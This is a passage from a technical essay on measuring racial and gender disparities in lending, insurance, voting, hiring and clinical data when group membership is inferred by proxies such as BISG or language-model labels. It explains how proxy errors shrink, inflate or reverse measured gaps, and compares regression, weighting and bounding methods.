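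Suppose the invented lender's proxy gives 200 of the 1,000 applicants a 60% chance of belonging to group B and the other 800 a 10% chance. If those probabilities are calibrated, 120 of the 200 and 80 of the 800 belong to B. With true approval rates of 80% for group A and 60% for group B, the lender approves 68% of the 200 and 78% of the 800.

- Hard labels call the 200 applicants B and the 800 A, so the measured gap is 10 points.
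- Weighted averages come to 72% for B and 77% for A, a gap of 5 points.
- Regression fits a line through the two approval rates. As the probability of B rises by 50 points, from 10% to 60%, approval falls by 10 points. Extending the line to probabilities of 0% and 100% gives 80% for A and 60% for B, which is the true gap of 20 points.

The correlation in this example is 0.5. The hard labels also put the right number of people in each group, so they show half of the true gap, while the weighted averages show a quarter.

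Weighted averages fail because they treat everyone with the same probability alike. The lender approves 68% of the 200 applicants, and the calculation assigns that rate to both groups, although the lender approves 80% of the A members among them and only 60% of the B members. Weighting would be correct if race made no further difference to the outcome once name and address were known. Regression needs nearly the opposite condition, that name and address make no further difference once race is known. If the lender treats Black and White applicants with the same name and address differently, weighting gives the wrong answer even if the probabilities are exactly right.

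*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) shows how large the error can be. In North Carolina's voter file, the share of voters registered as Democrats differed by 54.6 percentage points between Black and White voters. Weighting by BISG probabilities gave a gap of 24.1 points, or 44% of the true one. Under the $r^2$ formula, a correlation of 0.66 would shrink the gap by this much. That is close to the 0.70 for Black applicants in the CFPB's mortgage data, though the comparison is rough because the populations differ and the formula assumes two groups.

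For the other correlations in the mortgage data, the formula implies that weighted averages would keep about 66% of a gap between Hispanic applicants and everyone else. For American Indian and Alaska Native applicants, where the correlation was 0.06, they would keep less than 0.5% of such a gap.

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, prove the regression result for any number of groups. Each person has a row of probabilities, one for each group, and these rows form a matrix $\Phi$. If $Y$ lists everyone's outcomes, the estimated averages for all the groups are

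$$\hat\beta = (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Y.$$

The regression cannot estimate two groups' outcomes separately if their probabilities always rise and fall in proportion.

Fisher and colleagues also simulated loan applications from five groups with approval rates between 20% and 80%, using samples of up to 50,000. As the samples grew, the regression's error shrank towards zero, while estimates from hard labels and weighted averages converged to wrong values. On partly simulated mortgage data from Los Angeles, the typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates fell from 10.6 percentage points with standard weighting to 2.2 with their method. Not all of that improvement came from the regression, because they also left the address out of the proxy and adjusted the starting racial shares for income.

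Regression restores the size of the gap but not the lost information. The variance of its slope is about $\sigma^2/(n\,\text{Var}(p))$, so it needs $1/r^2$ times as many people as it would with the true attribute, the same factor as for any other use of the proxy. It also has to extrapolate when few people have probabilities near 0% or 100%. In the lender example, nobody's probability is above 60%, and a small error in either approval rate would grow as the line was extended to 100%.

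The regression also depends on calibration. If the true share of group members rises by only 7 points when the model's stated probability rises by 10, the regression keeps 70% of the gap. Overconfident probabilities, like those Dasanaike got from GPT-4o, would shrink the gap in this way. A hard label is the extreme case, because it replaces every probability with 0% or 100%. The true share of B members is $1-\text{NPV}$ among people labelled A and PPV among those labelled B, and the difference between these shares is the retention factor.

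### More than two groups

With two groups, errors unrelated to the outcome can only shrink the gap. With three or more, they can also create one between groups that fare equally well. Suppose a lender approves 80% of White applicants and 60% of both Black and Hispanic applicants. The proxy confuses Black and White applicants more often than it confuses either with Hispanic applicants:

| Label | White (%) | Black (%) | Hispanic (%) | Approval rate (%) |
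|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 90 | 8 | 2 | 78 |
| Black | 40 | 60 | 0 | 68 |
| Hispanic | 10 | 0 | 90 | 62 |

Black and Hispanic applicants each have a true gap of 20 points with White applicants, but the gap appears to be 10 points for Black applicants and 16 for Hispanic applicants. An auditor would also find a 6-point gap between Black and Hispanic applicants that does not exist.

*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) gives a general account of this problem. When an analyst replaces calibrated probabilities with something cruder, a matrix takes the place of the single retention factor. Its diagonal entries measure how much of each group's own gap remains, and the other entries measure how much of one group's gap leaks into another's. The gaps are undistorted only if the discarded information is uncorrelated with the information kept. An analyst can calculate the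 matrix from the probabilities alone, but it describes the distortion of the true gaps only if those probabilities are calibrated.

To see how this affects confidence intervals, Kurbucz simulated 8,000 people in four groups, 400 times over. Each regression compared three of the groups with the fourth. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The last two columns concern the comparison about which the probabilities carried the least information:

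| What the regression used | Share of each group's gap kept (%) | Interval width (% of full version) | Intervals containing the truth (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full probabilities | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Rounded to steps of 0.2 | 89, 89, 82 | 93 | 91 |
| Two most probable groups | 73, 75, 57 | 83 | 68 |
| Label if at least 60% probable | 47, 48, 35 | 82 | 53 |
| Most probable group | 41, 42, 30 | 61 | 1 |

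Using the most probable group as a hard label produced an interval that was centred on the wrong value and 39% narrower than it should have been. It contained the true value 1% of the time. The interval was too narrow because labels of 0 and 1 vary more than the probabilities they replace, and a regression treats that extra variation as extra information.

The same thing happens with two groups, and larger samples make it worse. If $\nu$ is the bias divided by the standard error, Kurbucz shows that the chance that a 95% interval contains the truth is about

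$$\Phi(1.96-\nu) - \Phi(-1.96-\nu),$$

where $\Phi$ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution. Take the good proxy from the earlier comparison, which shows a 10-point gap as 6.1 points, and a yes-or-no outcome split about evenly. With 1,000 people, the standard error is 3.7 points and the interval contains the true gap 82% of the time. With 10,000 people, it does so 9% of the time, and with 100,000 almost never. An analyst with calibrated probabilities can estimate this coverage before reporting an interval, using the regression on the full probabilities to estimate the bias.

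Kurbucz also tested the two approaches on real data, the voting histories of 464,700 people in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. The outcome was the number of November general elections between 2016 and 2024 in which each person had voted. The proxy was the Census Bureau's racial breakdown of each surname, and the analysis compared people within the same precinct. The table shows each group's turnout gap with White voters, in standard deviations:

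| Group | Self-reported race | Regression on probabilities | Hard labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |

Hard labels kept 82% of the Hispanic and Asian gaps but only 53% of the Black gap. The regression nearly recovered the large Hispanic and Asian gaps, but it found almost no gap for Black voters and did worse there than the hard labels. Kurbucz attributes this to national surname figures not being exactly calibrated for one county. An error of a few hundredths of a standard deviation makes little difference to a gap of half a standard deviation, but it can hide one as small as the Black–White gap.

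### Setting a requirement for a particular study

How closely a proxy must correlate with the true attribute depends on the size of the gap between groups and the number of records. A correlation of 0.3 may be enough to find a large gap in a million records, while 0.9 may be too low to find a small gap in a few thousand. An analyst can work out the requirement for each study.

1. Choose the smallest true gap worth detecting, $\Delta$, and estimate the outcome's standard deviation, $\sigma$. For a yes-or-no outcome with an average of $m$, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$.
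2. Find the group's base rate, $\pi$, in the population studied, and the number of people with a recorded outcome, $n$.
3. Calculate the lowest correlation that gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap:

$$r_{\min} = \frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta\sqrt{n\pi(1-\pi)}}.$$

4. Measure the proxy's correlation with the true attribute in a validation sample from the same population, and compare the lower end of its margin of error with $r_{\min}$.
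5. Calculate how much of the gap the planned analysis will keep: the retention factor for hard labels, $r^2$ for weighted averages, or all of it for regression on calibrated probabilities. If the analysis will shrink the gap, the analyst needs to correct the estimate or say that the true gap is probably larger.

The table gives $r_{\min}$ for a yes-or-no outcome split about evenly. A dash means the sample would be too small even if the true groups were known.

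| People | Base rate | 10-point gap | 5-point gap | 2-point gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 20% | 0.35 | 0.70 | – |
| 10,000 | 2% | 1.00 | – | – |
| 100,000 | 20% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 2% | 0.32 | 0.63 | – |

The correlation is hardest to measure for rare groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random validation sample of 1,000 people contains only about 20 of its members, so the margin of error on a sensitivity of 80% is about 18 percentage points. The analyst can instead recruit extra members of the group, provided they are typical of it, measure sensitivity and specificity separately, and combine them with the group's base rate in the population using the earlier formula for $r$. A correlation computed directly from the enlarged sample would be misleading, because the group is overrepresented in it.

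Suppose a chatbot operator wants to detect a 2-point difference between men and women in the share of unhelpful answers, which averages 10%. It has one answer from each of 20,000 users, 34% of whom are women. The outcome's standard deviation is 0.3, so the operator needs a correlation of at least 0.63 between inferred and true gender. Labels as good as Llama's, with a correlation of 0.49, would require about 32,000 users, and labeling errors would shrink the measured gap from 2 points to 1.1. If errors related to the outcome could plausibly produce a 1.1-point gap on their own, adding users would not show whether men and women actually receive different shares of unhelpful answers.

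## When the proxy's errors are related to the outcome

Suppose many members of group B in the lender's town are recent immigrants. The proxy correctly classifies members of long-established families by their names but misses many newcomers, whom the lender refuses more often because they have short credit histories. This is outcome-related error, meaning proxy error that is associated with the outcome even among people in the same true group. It can shrink, enlarge or reverse the measured gap between groups.

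The lender's proxy makes the same mistakes as before, missing 60 of the 200 members of B and wrongly labelling 40 of the 800 members of A. This time the lender approves 80% of group A and 75% of group B, a true gap of 5 points. It approves the 40 mislabelled members of A at the usual 80%. The table varies only how the 60 missed members of B fare, keeping the approval rate for group B as a whole at 75%:

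| Missed members of B | Their approval rate (%) | Rate for correctly labelled B (%) | Labelled A (%) | Labelled B (%) | Measured gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same as the rest of B | 75.0 | 75.0 | 79.6 | 76.1 | 3.5 |
| Do better | 90.0 | 68.6 | 80.7 | 71.1 | 9.6 |
| Do worse | 50.0 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 84.4 | −6.6 |

In all three rows, the confusion matrix is the same and the proxy is right 90% of the time. In the last row, an auditor would conclude that group B has the higher approval rate, but it has the lower one.

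To see where the error comes from, let $\varepsilon_i$ be person $i$'s outcome minus the average outcome of that person's true group. With $k$ as the retention factor,

$$\text{measured gap} = k\,(\mu_A-\mu_B) + \bigl(\bar\varepsilon_{\text{labelled A}} - \bar\varepsilon_{\text{labelled B}}\bigr).$$

The second term is zero when the errors are unrelated to the outcome. In the last row of the table, the lender approves 120 of the 140 correctly labelled members of B. That is 15 more than the group's average rate would give, so it approves 15 fewer of the members of B who were labelled A. This raises the rate for people labelled B by 15/180, or 8.3 points, and lowers the rate for people labelled A by 15/820, or 1.8 points. The two shifts total about 10 points, which is more than the 3.5 points that remain of the true gap, so the measured gap is reversed. Small gaps are the easiest to reverse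 because their first term is small.

### The range that two correlations allow

An analyst may know the proxy's correlation with the protected attribute, $r$, from a validation sample, and its correlation with the outcome, $s$, from the data. The correlation that matters is the one between the attribute and the outcome, $t$. To see what $r$ and $s$ say about it, rescale the attribute $G$, the outcome $Y$ and the proxy $L$ to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then split $G$ and $Y$ into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

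$$G = rL + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;U, \qquad Y = sL + \sqrt{1-s^2}\;V.$$

Multiplying the two equations and averaging gives

$$t = rs + \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}\;\text{Corr}(U,V).$$

Nothing in the data reveals the correlation between the remainders, which can be anything from −1 to 1. So $t$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$rs \pm \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}.$$

With $r=0.7$, about what BISG achieved for Black mortgage applicants, and $s=0.2$, $t$ can be anywhere from −0.56 to 0.84. The sign of $t$ is certain only if $r^2+s^2$ exceeds 1. When $s$ is 0.2, $r$ must be above 0.98, and no proxy described so far comes close to that.

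Any method that produces a single number relies on an assumption about the remainders. For calibrated probabilities, weighted averages rely on the remainders being uncorrelated, which gives $t = rs = 0.14$. Regression on the probabilities relies on the proxy being related to the outcome only through the true group, which gives $t = s/r = 0.29$. Both answers are well inside the range, and we cannot tell from $r$ and $s$ alone which is closer to the truth.

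### The narrowest possible bounds

For yes-or-no outcomes the true range is narrower, since no group can have an approval rate below 0% or above 100%. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) calculate the exact range in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. They consider an analyst with two datasets. One contains outcomes and proxy variables, such as surname and address. The other, such as a census, contains the same proxy variables and the protected attribute. Neither dataset shows how the attribute and the outcome are related among people with the same surname and address.

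Take the people who share a proxy value $z$. If a share $p_z$ of them belongs to group B and the lender approves a share $y_z$, then the share who both belong to B and get approval must satisfy

$$\max(0,\;p_z+y_z-1) \;\le\; P(\text{B and approved}\mid z) \;\le\; \min(p_z,\;y_z).$$

Adding up the lower limits over all proxy values gives the fewest approvals group B could have had, and adding up the upper limits gives the most. Group A had the remaining approvals in each case.

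In the original lender example, the true gap was 20 points and the measured gap was 14. The lender approved 116 of the 180 people labelled B. Of those 180, 140 truly belong to B, so the lender approved between 76 and 116 of them. Another 60 members of B are among the 820 people labelled A, and the lender could have approved none or all of them. Group B's approval rate is therefore between 76/200 and 176/200, or 38% and 88%. The remaining approvals give group A a rate of 85.5% in the first case and 73% in the second. The true gap could be anything from 47.5 points in favour of A to 15 points in favour of B. The correlation formula gives a wider range for the same data, from 87 points in favour of A to 69 in favour of B.

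These bounds are sharp, meaning that every value inside them fits the data, so only better proxies or further assumptions can narrow them. Kallus and colleagues prove that the bounds shrink to a single value only if the proxy variables determine either the group or the outcome of practically everyone. Assuming that group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxy values also gives a single value, but the researchers consider this assumption unrealistic because a surname and an address rarely capture everything that links race to a lending decision.

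They tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications with self-reported race, using the applicant's county, income or both as proxy variables. All the ranges for the gap between one racial group and everyone else contained the true value, but they were wide and all included zero. Using both county and income gave almost the same ranges as using county alone.

Better proxies gave a more useful answer in a study of 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The decision was whether an algorithm recommended a high dose, and the proxies were genetic markers strongly related to both race and the right dose. The bounds excluded zero for one comparison, showing that among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others.

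### Errors that follow the neighbourhood

Bounds show which errors are possible without showing which are typical. Errors in proxies that use addresses often follow one pattern, because where people live is related to both their race and their income. Chen and colleagues explain the effects of this pattern with two hypothetical lenders.

Each lender serves a rich neighbourhood and a poor one, with 100 applicants in each. Group A makes up 70 of the applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 30 in the poor one, and group B makes up the rest. An address-based proxy gives everyone in the rich neighbourhood a 70% chance of belonging to A, and everyone in the poor one a 30% chance. Converting these probabilities to hard labels puts everyone in the rich neighbourhood in A and everyone in the poor one in B.

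The first lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one. The second lender approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. Chen and colleagues calculate the first two rows of this table, and the others follow from the same numbers:

| Gap in favour of A (points) | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---:|---:|
| True groups | 40 | 10 |
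| Hard labels | 100 | 46 |
| Weighted averages | 40 | 18.4 |
| Regression on the probabilities | 250 | 115 |

Hard labels exaggerate the first lender's gap because the members of B they miss are the ones who live in the rich neighbourhood and get approval. Regression does far worse because it assumes that neighbourhood affects approval only through race. It therefore attributes the entire difference in approval between the neighbourhoods to a 40-point difference in the chance of belonging to A. The mistake is obvious here because the estimated gap is above 100 points, which is impossible. In milder cases the regression would give a wrong answer that looked plausible.

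Weighted averages are exactly right for the first lender, which treats neighbours alike. They are wrong for the second, where members of B do 10 points better than their neighbours in A. With $Z$ for the proxy variables and $\mathbb{1}_u$ equal to 1 for members of group $u$ and 0 for everyone else, Chen and colleagues show that in large samples

$$\text{weighted rate} - \text{true rate} = -\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Cov}(\mathbb{1}_u, Y \mid Z)\bigr]}{P(u)}.$$

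Weighting overstates the gap when members of the disadvantaged group do better than other people with the same proxy values, such as the same neighbourhood, and understates it when they do worse. Hard labels are affected by these differences within neighbourhoods and by differences between neighbourhoods, which can bias the estimated gap in opposite directions.

Hard labels and weighting erred in opposite directions on about 17 million real mortgage applications, with the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract as the proxy. Hard labels overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants because they mainly picked out Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group predominated. These applicants had lower approval rates than Black and Hispanic applicants living elsewhere. Weighting understated the same gaps because most people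 lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

The overstatement also grew when Chen and colleagues raised the threshold for assigning a label from 50% to 90%, which left 63% of applicants unlabelled, up from 6.5%. They warn against concluding that a low threshold is safer, because its error was smaller only because two opposing errors happened to offset each other. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who are more evenly spread across neighbourhoods, hard labels could overstate or understate the gap depending on the threshold.

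Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied applications for small-business loans on Lendio, an online marketplace, and also found that BISG understated racial gaps in approval, in this case by 43%. According to Fisher and colleagues, weighting by BISG probabilities gave a gap of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when the probabilities came from images. The image-based benchmark is therefore also a prediction, and is closer to how others see applicants than to how they describe themselves. The understatement was larger for traditional lenders than for fintech lenders, so the proxy could distort a comparison between the two kinds of lender as well as the gap at each one.

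Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, show that a proxy's errors can closely follow income. They applied BISG, with party registration added, to the voter files of Florida and North Carolina. The method labelled 85% of voters correctly but missed about a third of Black voters. It missed about half of Black voters in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of them in the richest tracts. BISG relies on addresses to distinguish Black voters from White voters, so it usually labels a Black resident of a rich, mostly White tract as White.

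As a result, the people BISG labels Black are poorer than Black voters in general. In North Carolina, the median tract income was $48,435 for voters who reported being Black, but $41,193 for those BISG labelled Black. The figure for White voters hardly changed. The income gap between Black and White voters therefore appeared to be $21,080, which is 55% larger than the true gap of $13,567.

The measured gap in voter turnout was even further off, at 30.3 percentage points instead of 4.3. This was partly because Argyle and Barber followed the usual practice of dividing the number of voters in each group by census counts of its adult citizens. Black voters whom BISG mislabelled were missing from their group's voter count but were still included in the census count. Calculating turnout among registered voters, using the same labels for both counts, would avoid that mismatch, but not the other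 effects of the errors.

### Two sources of error in insurance prices

Xin and colleagues separate the effect of mixing groups from the effect of errors related to the outcome. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to car-insurance prices, assigning each voter the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They compared premiums by self-reported race and by BIFSG labels, which were right for 81% of voters.

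If $\beta_k$ is the true average premium of group $k$ relative to White voters, $n_{k\to j}$ the number of members of $k$ whom the proxy labels $j$, and $\tilde n_j$ the total number labelled $j$, then mixing alone gives the people labelled $j$ an average of

$$\tilde\beta_j = \frac{\sum_k n_{k\to j}\,\beta_k}{\tilde n_j}.$$

Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Only 74% of the people labelled Black were Black, and most of the others were White, so by this formula the labelled group's average should be $2.08 above that of true White voters. The people labelled White included 140,072 Black voters, which helps to raise their average by $0.37. The difference between the two labelled groups is $1.71. This table compares that calculation with the actual results, in dollars a month above the premium of White voters:

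| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Proxy race |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Mixing shrinks every gap, and outcome-related error then widens every gap. It adds only $0.09 for Asian voters but $1.71 for Black voters, which doubles the gap that remained after mixing and makes the final gap 29% larger than the true one. An auditor who saw only the last column would also conclude that Black drivers face the largest gap, when Hispanic drivers do.

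In these data, neighbours of the same age and sex have the same premium whatever their race, so the error must arise mainly from where people live. BIFSG too often labels the White residents of heavily Black ZIP codes as Black, and premiums there are higher. It also labels many Black residents of mostly White ZIP codes as White. For every 100 Black residents a ZIP code had beyond the number expected from the statewide share, the proxy's count rose by about 122. (The paper defines this error with the opposite sign, but its totals fit only this reading.)

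Standard statistical controls did not remove the error. After adjusting for age, sex and each ZIP code's family income, poverty and unemployment, Xin and colleagues found a Black–White difference of $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with proxy race, which is still 31% too large. Real premiums also depend on driving records and often on credit, so the error may be a different size for an actual insurer.

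### Labels from a language model

A language model can label a name without knowing the neighbourhood, so its errors should depend less on income. Dasanaike tested this on the Florida and North Carolina voter samples. Two of the outcomes vary with place: frequent voting, which means turning out for half or more of the 2012–2018 general elections, and living in a neighbourhood with above-median income. The third, registering as a Democrat, depends much less on place. For each outcome and state, he compared Black, Hispanic and Asian voters with White voters, making 18 comparisons in all. These six show the range of results, in percentage points relative to White voters:

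| Comparison | True gap | BISG | Gemini's labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black, higher-income area, Florida | −28.6 | −12.4 | −24.1 |
| Asian, higher-income area, Florida | +7.5 | +15.0 | +11.8 |
| Hispanic, higher-income area, Florida | −3.5 | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Black, frequent voting, North Carolina | −2.3 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Black, Democrats, North Carolina | +58.3 | +17.4 | +40.5 |
| Asian, Democrats, Florida | +6.0 | −8.9 | −1.5 |

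On average, estimates from Gemini's labels differed from the true gap by 2.1 points for the two outcomes that vary with place, compared with 5.6 for BISG. For party registration, they differed by 10.8 points, compared with 22.7 for BISG. Six other language models also had smaller average errors than BISG on the first two outcomes, between 2.7 and 3.8 points. As in the accuracy tests, the racially balanced samples probably put BISG at a disadvantage.

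Both methods gave the wrong sign in 4 of the 18 comparisons. Gemini's wrong-signed gaps were all smaller than 2 points, so an analyst would probably have read them as no difference. Among Asian voters, BISG showed a deficit of Democrats of 8.9 points in Florida and 10.5 points in North Carolina, when both states actually had a surplus of about 6 points.

Outcome-related error may explain little of that reversal, because with more than two groups, mixing the groups can reverse a gap by itself. Gemini missed 18% of Florida's Black voters, who are far more likely than White voters to be Democrats. If it labelled nearly all of those it missed as White, they would raise the Democratic share of the "White" group by about 7 points, enough to turn a 6-point Asian surplus over White voters into a small deficit.

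Dasanaike also measured how much more often each method labelled minority voters White in richer areas. For Black voters in North Carolina, each extra $10,000 of local median income raised the odds of this error by 18% with BISG and 7% with Gemini. In Alabama and South Carolina, the relationship was also about half as strong with Gemini as with BISG. But in Florida it was slightly stronger, at 11% with Gemini and 9% with BISG.

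For Hispanic voters, Gemini's errors were about as strongly related to income as BISG's. Hispanic voters whose names resemble those of White voters tend to live in richer neighbourhoods, so leaving the address out of the prompt can't remove the relationship between errors and income. For Asian voters there was little to improve, because their names are distinctive enough that BISG seldom relies on the address.

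Replacing Gemini's labels with well-calibrated probabilities made the estimated gaps less accurate. Dasanaike used the probabilities from the classifier trained on those labels to draw a race for each voter, repeated this 500 times, and combined the results into confidence intervals. The intervals contained the true gap in 5 of the 12 comparisons on voting and neighbourhood income, and in none of the 6 on party registration. The estimates were off by an average of 6.6 points for the first two outcomes and 24.5 for party, about as far as BISG's.

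Random draws account for uncertainty about which group each person belongs to, but the draws don't use the person's outcome. Averaging over many draws gives the same answer as weighting by the probabilities, so it also shrinks the party gap. The standard errors were under 2 points because they measured only the variation between draws and between samples of voters, and neither reflects this bias.

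## When the prediction and the outcome come from the same text

In the studies of voters, the proxy came from names and addresses, and outcomes such as turnout came from separate records. With text, one document can supply both. Suppose a language model predicts applicants' sex from their job applications, and a hiring system scores the same applications. If both systems respond to formal writing, comparing predicted men with predicted women mostly compares formal writers with informal ones. A single number can cause the same problem. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a lender that uses the length of a person's credit history, which helps to predict repayment but also reveals age.

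### Formal and informal applicants

A hypothetical employer has 500 female and 500 male applicants. Of the women, 300 write informally and 200 formally. Of the men, 200 write informally and 300 formally. The hiring system gives every formal application 70 points and every informal one 50, whatever the applicant's sex. Women average 58 points and men 62, so the true gap is 4 points.

The language model labels every informal writer a woman and every formal writer a man, which is right for 60% of applicants. The people labelled women all score 50 and those labelled men all score 70, so the measured gap is 20 points. This proxy has a retention factor of 0.2, so mixing the groups would by itself have shrunk the true gap from 4 points to 0.8. The other 19.2 points of the measured gap are outcome-related error. If half of each sex wrote informally, the labels would be no better than guesses and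 the true gap would be zero, but the measured gap would still be 20 points.

The measured gap also barely changes when the hiring system really does treat women differently. Suppose it sees the applicants' first names, which the labelling model does not, and takes $d$ points off every woman's score. Then

$$\text{true gap} = 4 + d, \qquad \text{measured gap} = 20 + 0.2\,d.$$

| Treatment of women | True gap (points) | Measured gap (points) |
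|---|---:|---:|
| 10 points added | −6 | 18 |
| No difference | 4 | 20 |
| 10 points taken off | 14 | 22 |

The auditor can't solve this by comparing only applications written in the same style, because everyone with the same style has the same label. The 20-point penalty for informal writing is a real finding, but to work out how much it disadvantages women, the auditor needs to know how many women and men write informally.

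### Dialect as a label for race

Researchers often use African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, to represent Black users. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to it. They chose requests for medical, legal and salary advice for which the right answer did not depend on the user's race. GPT-5 nano rewrote the requests in AAVE, and a native speaker reviewed the results.

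The dialect affected OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, more than the other two models in the study. Depending on the kind of advice, its average answer to the AAVE requests was 1.04, 1.08 or 0.92 times its average answer to the same requests in standard English. But OLMo never answered "Black" when the researchers asked it to infer the race of the AAVE users, so there was no sign that it had connected the wording with race.

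The effect of dialect can be much larger than the gap between racial groups. Suppose a chatbot advises 60% of people who describe a symptom in standard English to see a doctor, but only 50% of those who describe it in AAVE. If 20% of Black users and no White users write in AAVE, the gap between dialects is 10 points and the gap between races is 2 points. An auditor who labels only the AAVE writers Black would report a racial gap of 10 points. The auditor would also count the other 80% of Black users as White, and so could not see how the chatbot treated them.

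### Clinical notes

Doctors and nurses write clinical notes, so a prediction of a patient's race from these notes depends partly on how staff see and treat the patient, which is often what the auditor wants to measure.

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied nursing notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and New York. They removed explicit mentions of race and trained classifiers to predict self-reported race from the remaining text. Given one Black and one White patient at random, the best classifier ranked the Black patient as more likely to be Black 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York. Without the 25 words most predictive of each race, the Boston figure fell to 73%.

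Some of these words name illnesses that are more common among Black patients, such as sickle cell disease. Others probably reflect the staff who wrote the notes. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" pointed to White patients, perhaps because nurses are less likely to notice these signs on darker skin. Notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. One model changed its prediction from Black to White when the researchers added a remark containing the words "loving and caring".

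Suppose an auditor uses such a classifier to check whether nurses overlook skin damage in Black patients. The classifier is more likely to label a Black patient White if the nurse recorded redness, and to label a White patient Black if the nurse did not. The audit could therefore find a gap even if nurses recorded redness equally often for both groups.

Systems that recommend treatment can pick up the same words. Adam and colleagues simulated a treatment that eligible Black patients received less often than eligible White patients, then trained a model to recommend it from notes that did not mention race. When the gap in the training data was 30 points, the gap in the model's recommendations was nearly 10.

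They also showed ten notes to each of 42 doctors, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. They concluded that human reviewers would struggle to notice a model relying on race. But they had chosen four notes their model classified correctly, four it got wrong and two it was unsure about. The model would have scored about 50% on these notes, so the test does not show that the model was better than the doctors.

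Later studies also find that clinicians write differently about different groups, though the frequency depends on what the researchers count. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* found language casting doubt on the patient's account in 71% of 54,936 hospital admission notes, and more often in notes on Black patients than on White patients. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* found terms that undermined a patient's credibility in only 0.82% of 13 million notes. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* found more stigmatising language about Black patients than about White patients, but also more language that respected their autonomy. Either kind of difference can help a model predict race. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), which uses notes from the same Boston hospital, identifies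 race-predicting features inside two of Google's Gemma 2 language models.

### Party registration as an input

Extra fields in a prompt can create the same dependence. Dasanaike found that giving Gemini a voter's party raised its accuracy by two points, but using these more accurate labels can make a comparison of party across groups much worse.

Suppose 1,000 voters have names that reveal nothing about race. Half are Democrats, of whom 60% are Black and 40% White, and half are Republicans, of whom 10% are Black and 90% White. In total, 300 of the 350 Black voters are Democrats (86%), compared with 200 of the 650 White voters (31%), so the true gap is 55 points. The table shows what an analyst would find with and without party as an input:

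| Proxy | Labels correct (%) | Measured gap in party (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most probable race, without party | 65 | No "Black" group to compare |
| Most probable race, with party | 75 | 100 |
| Weighting by probability, without party | – | 0 |
| Weighting by probability, with party | – | 55 |

Including party in the prediction makes the labels more accurate, but every voter labeled Black is then a Democrat and every voter labeled White a Republican. Weighting voters by their predicted probabilities still gives the right answer because the probabilities are calibrated within each party. Adding up the probabilities of being Black over the Democrats gives the true number of Black Democrats, and adding them up over everyone gives the true number of Black voters.

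An analyst can use the outcome as an input, but only with probabilities that are calibrated for each value of the outcome. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) takes this approach with about 200,000 North Carolina voters, training a separate version of BISG for each party on half of them and testing it on the other half. The other methods it tests consistently over- or underestimate each party's share of a racial group. Leaving party out does not guarantee accurate estimates either. When McCartan and colleagues estimated party registration separately for people who did and did not vote in 2020, hard labels and weighting were both off by more than 10 points for Black voters.

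Calibrating the probabilities within each party requires some records that contain both race and party. A language model has presumably learned from its training text how race and party are related, but an analyst has no reason to expect that relationship to hold among the voters in a particular county.

### Labels from the model under audit

The dependence is strongest when the audited model, or a closely related one, also labels the users. The labels record which users the model infers to be Black or female, and its answers to those users may depend on the same inference.

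Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to infer users' race, then tested whether its advice followed the inferred race or the race the prompt was meant to signal. GPT-5.2's salary recommendations differed by $1,239 between the races it inferred, but by only $238 between the races the prompts signalled. Inferred race predicted the advice in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and in all seven its effect was larger than that of the signalled race. A model's answer to a direct question about race may not show what influenced its advice, but an auditor who used those answers as labels would get the larger gap.

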